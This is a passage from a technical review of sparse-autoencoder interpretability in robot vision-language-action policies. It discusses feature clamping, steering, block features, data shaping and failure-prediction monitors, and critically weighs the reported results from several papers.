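| Spatial, move −x | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Spatial, move down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Object, move down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Goal, move +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
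| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

This is the best evidence so far that named features can control a robot's movements, because the robot moves in the direction the feature's name predicts, and random edits don't have this effect. But clamping a feature above its natural maximum doesn't show how much the policy relies on it in ordinary use. Removing the "move up" feature and counting upward movements would test that. Some of the 14 features were also named less reliably than others. If no feature for a concept had a name that stayed accurate on new episodes, the researchers used the one that best matched the concept, provided its precision was above 0.5.

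The last column contains evidence for both redundancy and wrong naming. For "move down", combining all the features with that name worked better than clamping one, as expected if each contributes to the movement. For "move −x" on the Spatial suite, one feature raised the share to 0.99, but the combination reached only 0.20. Some "move −x" features probably do not push the arm in that direction, even though they fire at the right times.

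Clamping features in π0.5 moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping a feature named "+x" lowered the share of steps towards +x from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. Clamping a feature that agreed weakly with "−x", but whose precision was too low for it to be given that name, raised the share towards +x to 1.00 and made every rollout fail.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are correct and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes decisions. Classifiers trained on labelled data to recognise the same decisions also produced reversed directions, so the SAE probably did not cause the reversal.

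The denoising process offers a possible explanation. If $x_s$ is the partly denoised action after a fraction $s$ of the process, and $a$ is the action the policy is aiming for, the correct velocity is

$$v = \frac{a - x_s}{1 - s}$$

Suppose the intended action is $a = 0.4$ and the partly finished action is $x_s = 0.3$ halfway through. The velocity should then be +0.2. If an edit makes the network treat $x_s$ as 0.5, the velocity becomes −0.2, and the action moves the other way. A feature could therefore predict movement towards +x because it tracks the partly finished action, yet cause the opposite movement when clamped. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by holding $x_s$ fixed, changing the intended action, and checking which of the two the feature follows.

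Whatever the cause, the π0.5 result shows that a feature with a precise name may not have the expected effect on behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues report no clamping results for LingBot-VLA and have not yet tried clamping on their physical robot.

### Steering with an SAE trained on text

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) used an SAE trained on the language model Llama 3, not on robot data. They inserted it at layer 25 of a VLA similar to Magma, which contains the same language model. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, they compared pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close. They averaged the differences in SAE feature activations across these pairs and added a multiple of the average while the policy ran.

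The robot then kept its gripper open for longer. Feature 4909 contributed most to the difference, but steering it also activated many other features. The result suggests that features learned from text can remain useful after a language model has become part of a robot policy. However, it doesn't show whether a named feature controls the behaviour its name describes, because the researchers chose the direction by comparing robot inputs, not by reading what feature 4909 means in text.

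The intervention also replaced the original activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so it added the reconstruction error of an SAE that had not been trained on the robot's activations. The paper reports no random-direction control. The gripper has only two states, so a disturbance could easily favour "open" by chance. Running the policy with the unedited reconstruction and with random edits of equal size would show how much of the effect comes from the chosen direction.

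### Features with more than one dimension

Since an SAE feature can vary only in strength, an SAE may split a continuous quantity such as the position of a robot's hand among many features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses features that are small blocks of numbers:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

Each $z_g$ might contain three numbers, with a direction for each in $D_g$. The method selects whole blocks, so the numbers in a block are active together. The researchers trained both these block features and ordinary SAEs on about 52 million separate token activations from 45,344 episodes, mainly to avoid comparing the new method with a poorly trained SAE.

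MolmoAct2 was tested on scenes with two objects, where the instruction named one and the edit was meant to redirect the arm to the other. An automated search selected features that worked on some episodes, and these features were then tested on others. A recovery of 100% means that the edit moved the predicted trajectory as far as patching the full activation did.

| Place of the edit | Block features used | Recovery | SAE features used | Recovery |
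|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The paper describes the block features as more compact for edits to the name and the image. But each block contains three numbers, so 2.15 blocks have about 6.5 adjustable numbers, compared with 3.5 for the SAE. Counted this way, the SAE needs fewer numbers in all three rows. The paper also finds that removing a block changes the predicted hand position more than removing an SAE feature does, but removing a block removes three numbers at once.

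The results from complete rollouts favour block features more clearly. The researchers edited the object's name throughout the task and randomised the positions of the objects and the basket. With block features, the robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 with SAE features. The average number of features was similar, at 2.3 and 2.5. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but the trials cover only three pairs of objects. Because the search selected features for their effect on the arm, the results show that these features can control the robot's choice, but do not test whether names given in advance would have predicted that effect.

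The paper also uses a feature to change a policy through its training data. One block feature in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 so that it did not learn from the actions around these moments, which made up 1.38% of training tokens. To test the fine-tuned policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and measured how long the robot took to reopen it.

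According to the paper's table, the average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for the best alternative way of selecting data. Its text gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials. These results are good evidence that the feature identifies examples of recovery, but they don't show that it controls recovery, because removing the same examples would have the same effect even if the original policy ignored the feature.

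### Do SAE features help predict failures?

A feature can be useful for predicting behaviour without controlling it. Ahmed and colleagues trained monitors to detect failing rollouts from the recent activity of named features, and compared them with monitors that used the original activations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed rollout a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

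| Policy and task | Named features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, physical cup task | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Neither input is consistently better. For the simulated π0.5, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The monitor with named features raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, compared with 6% for the other monitor, but with 88 such rollouts, the difference is only two or three false alarms. It also caught 99% of failures, compared with 95%, and raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. The faster warning could be useful if a larger test confirms it.

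An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information about the outcome. It can only make existing information easier for a monitor to learn or for a person to understand. Helping people understand is the better reason to use named features, although the explanations built from them were often wrong about the type of failure.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also found that SAE features predicted a rollout's outcome about as well as the original activations did. They ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks and based each prediction on the previous 40 steps. The AUROC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with the original activations.

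They also ran a harder test of whether the warning came early enough to help. They reran the policy several times from each restored simulator state to estimate its chance of success, and defined the point of no return as the moment after which that estimate stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with the original activations, but the confidence intervals (0.62–0.79 and 0.57–0.74) overlap substantially. These scores are not directly comparable with π0.5's 0.991, because that monitor could also use evidence from after the failure had begun.

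The choice of alarm threshold involves a difficult trade-off:

| Alarm threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Rogers and colleagues also looked for features associated with particular outcomes. Of the 30 rollouts that activated feature 1578 most strongly, 28 succeeded, and the feature was often active while the robot carried an object to a basket. Of the top 30 rollouts for feature 480, 29 failed, and the feature was most active when the robot stayed almost still near its target. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of rollouts on one task with two moka pots, so a feature that responded only to that task could also look like a failure feature. This is less likely to explain feature 480 because its top 30 rollouts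 came from four tasks.

The researchers present these patterns as possible causes of success and failure, but so far there is only evidence that the patterns and outcomes occur together. Feature 480 may keep the robot still, or it may become active because the robot has already stalled. To help tell which, researchers could suppress the feature as soon as its activation rises and compare the results with those of suppressing a random feature of similar strength.
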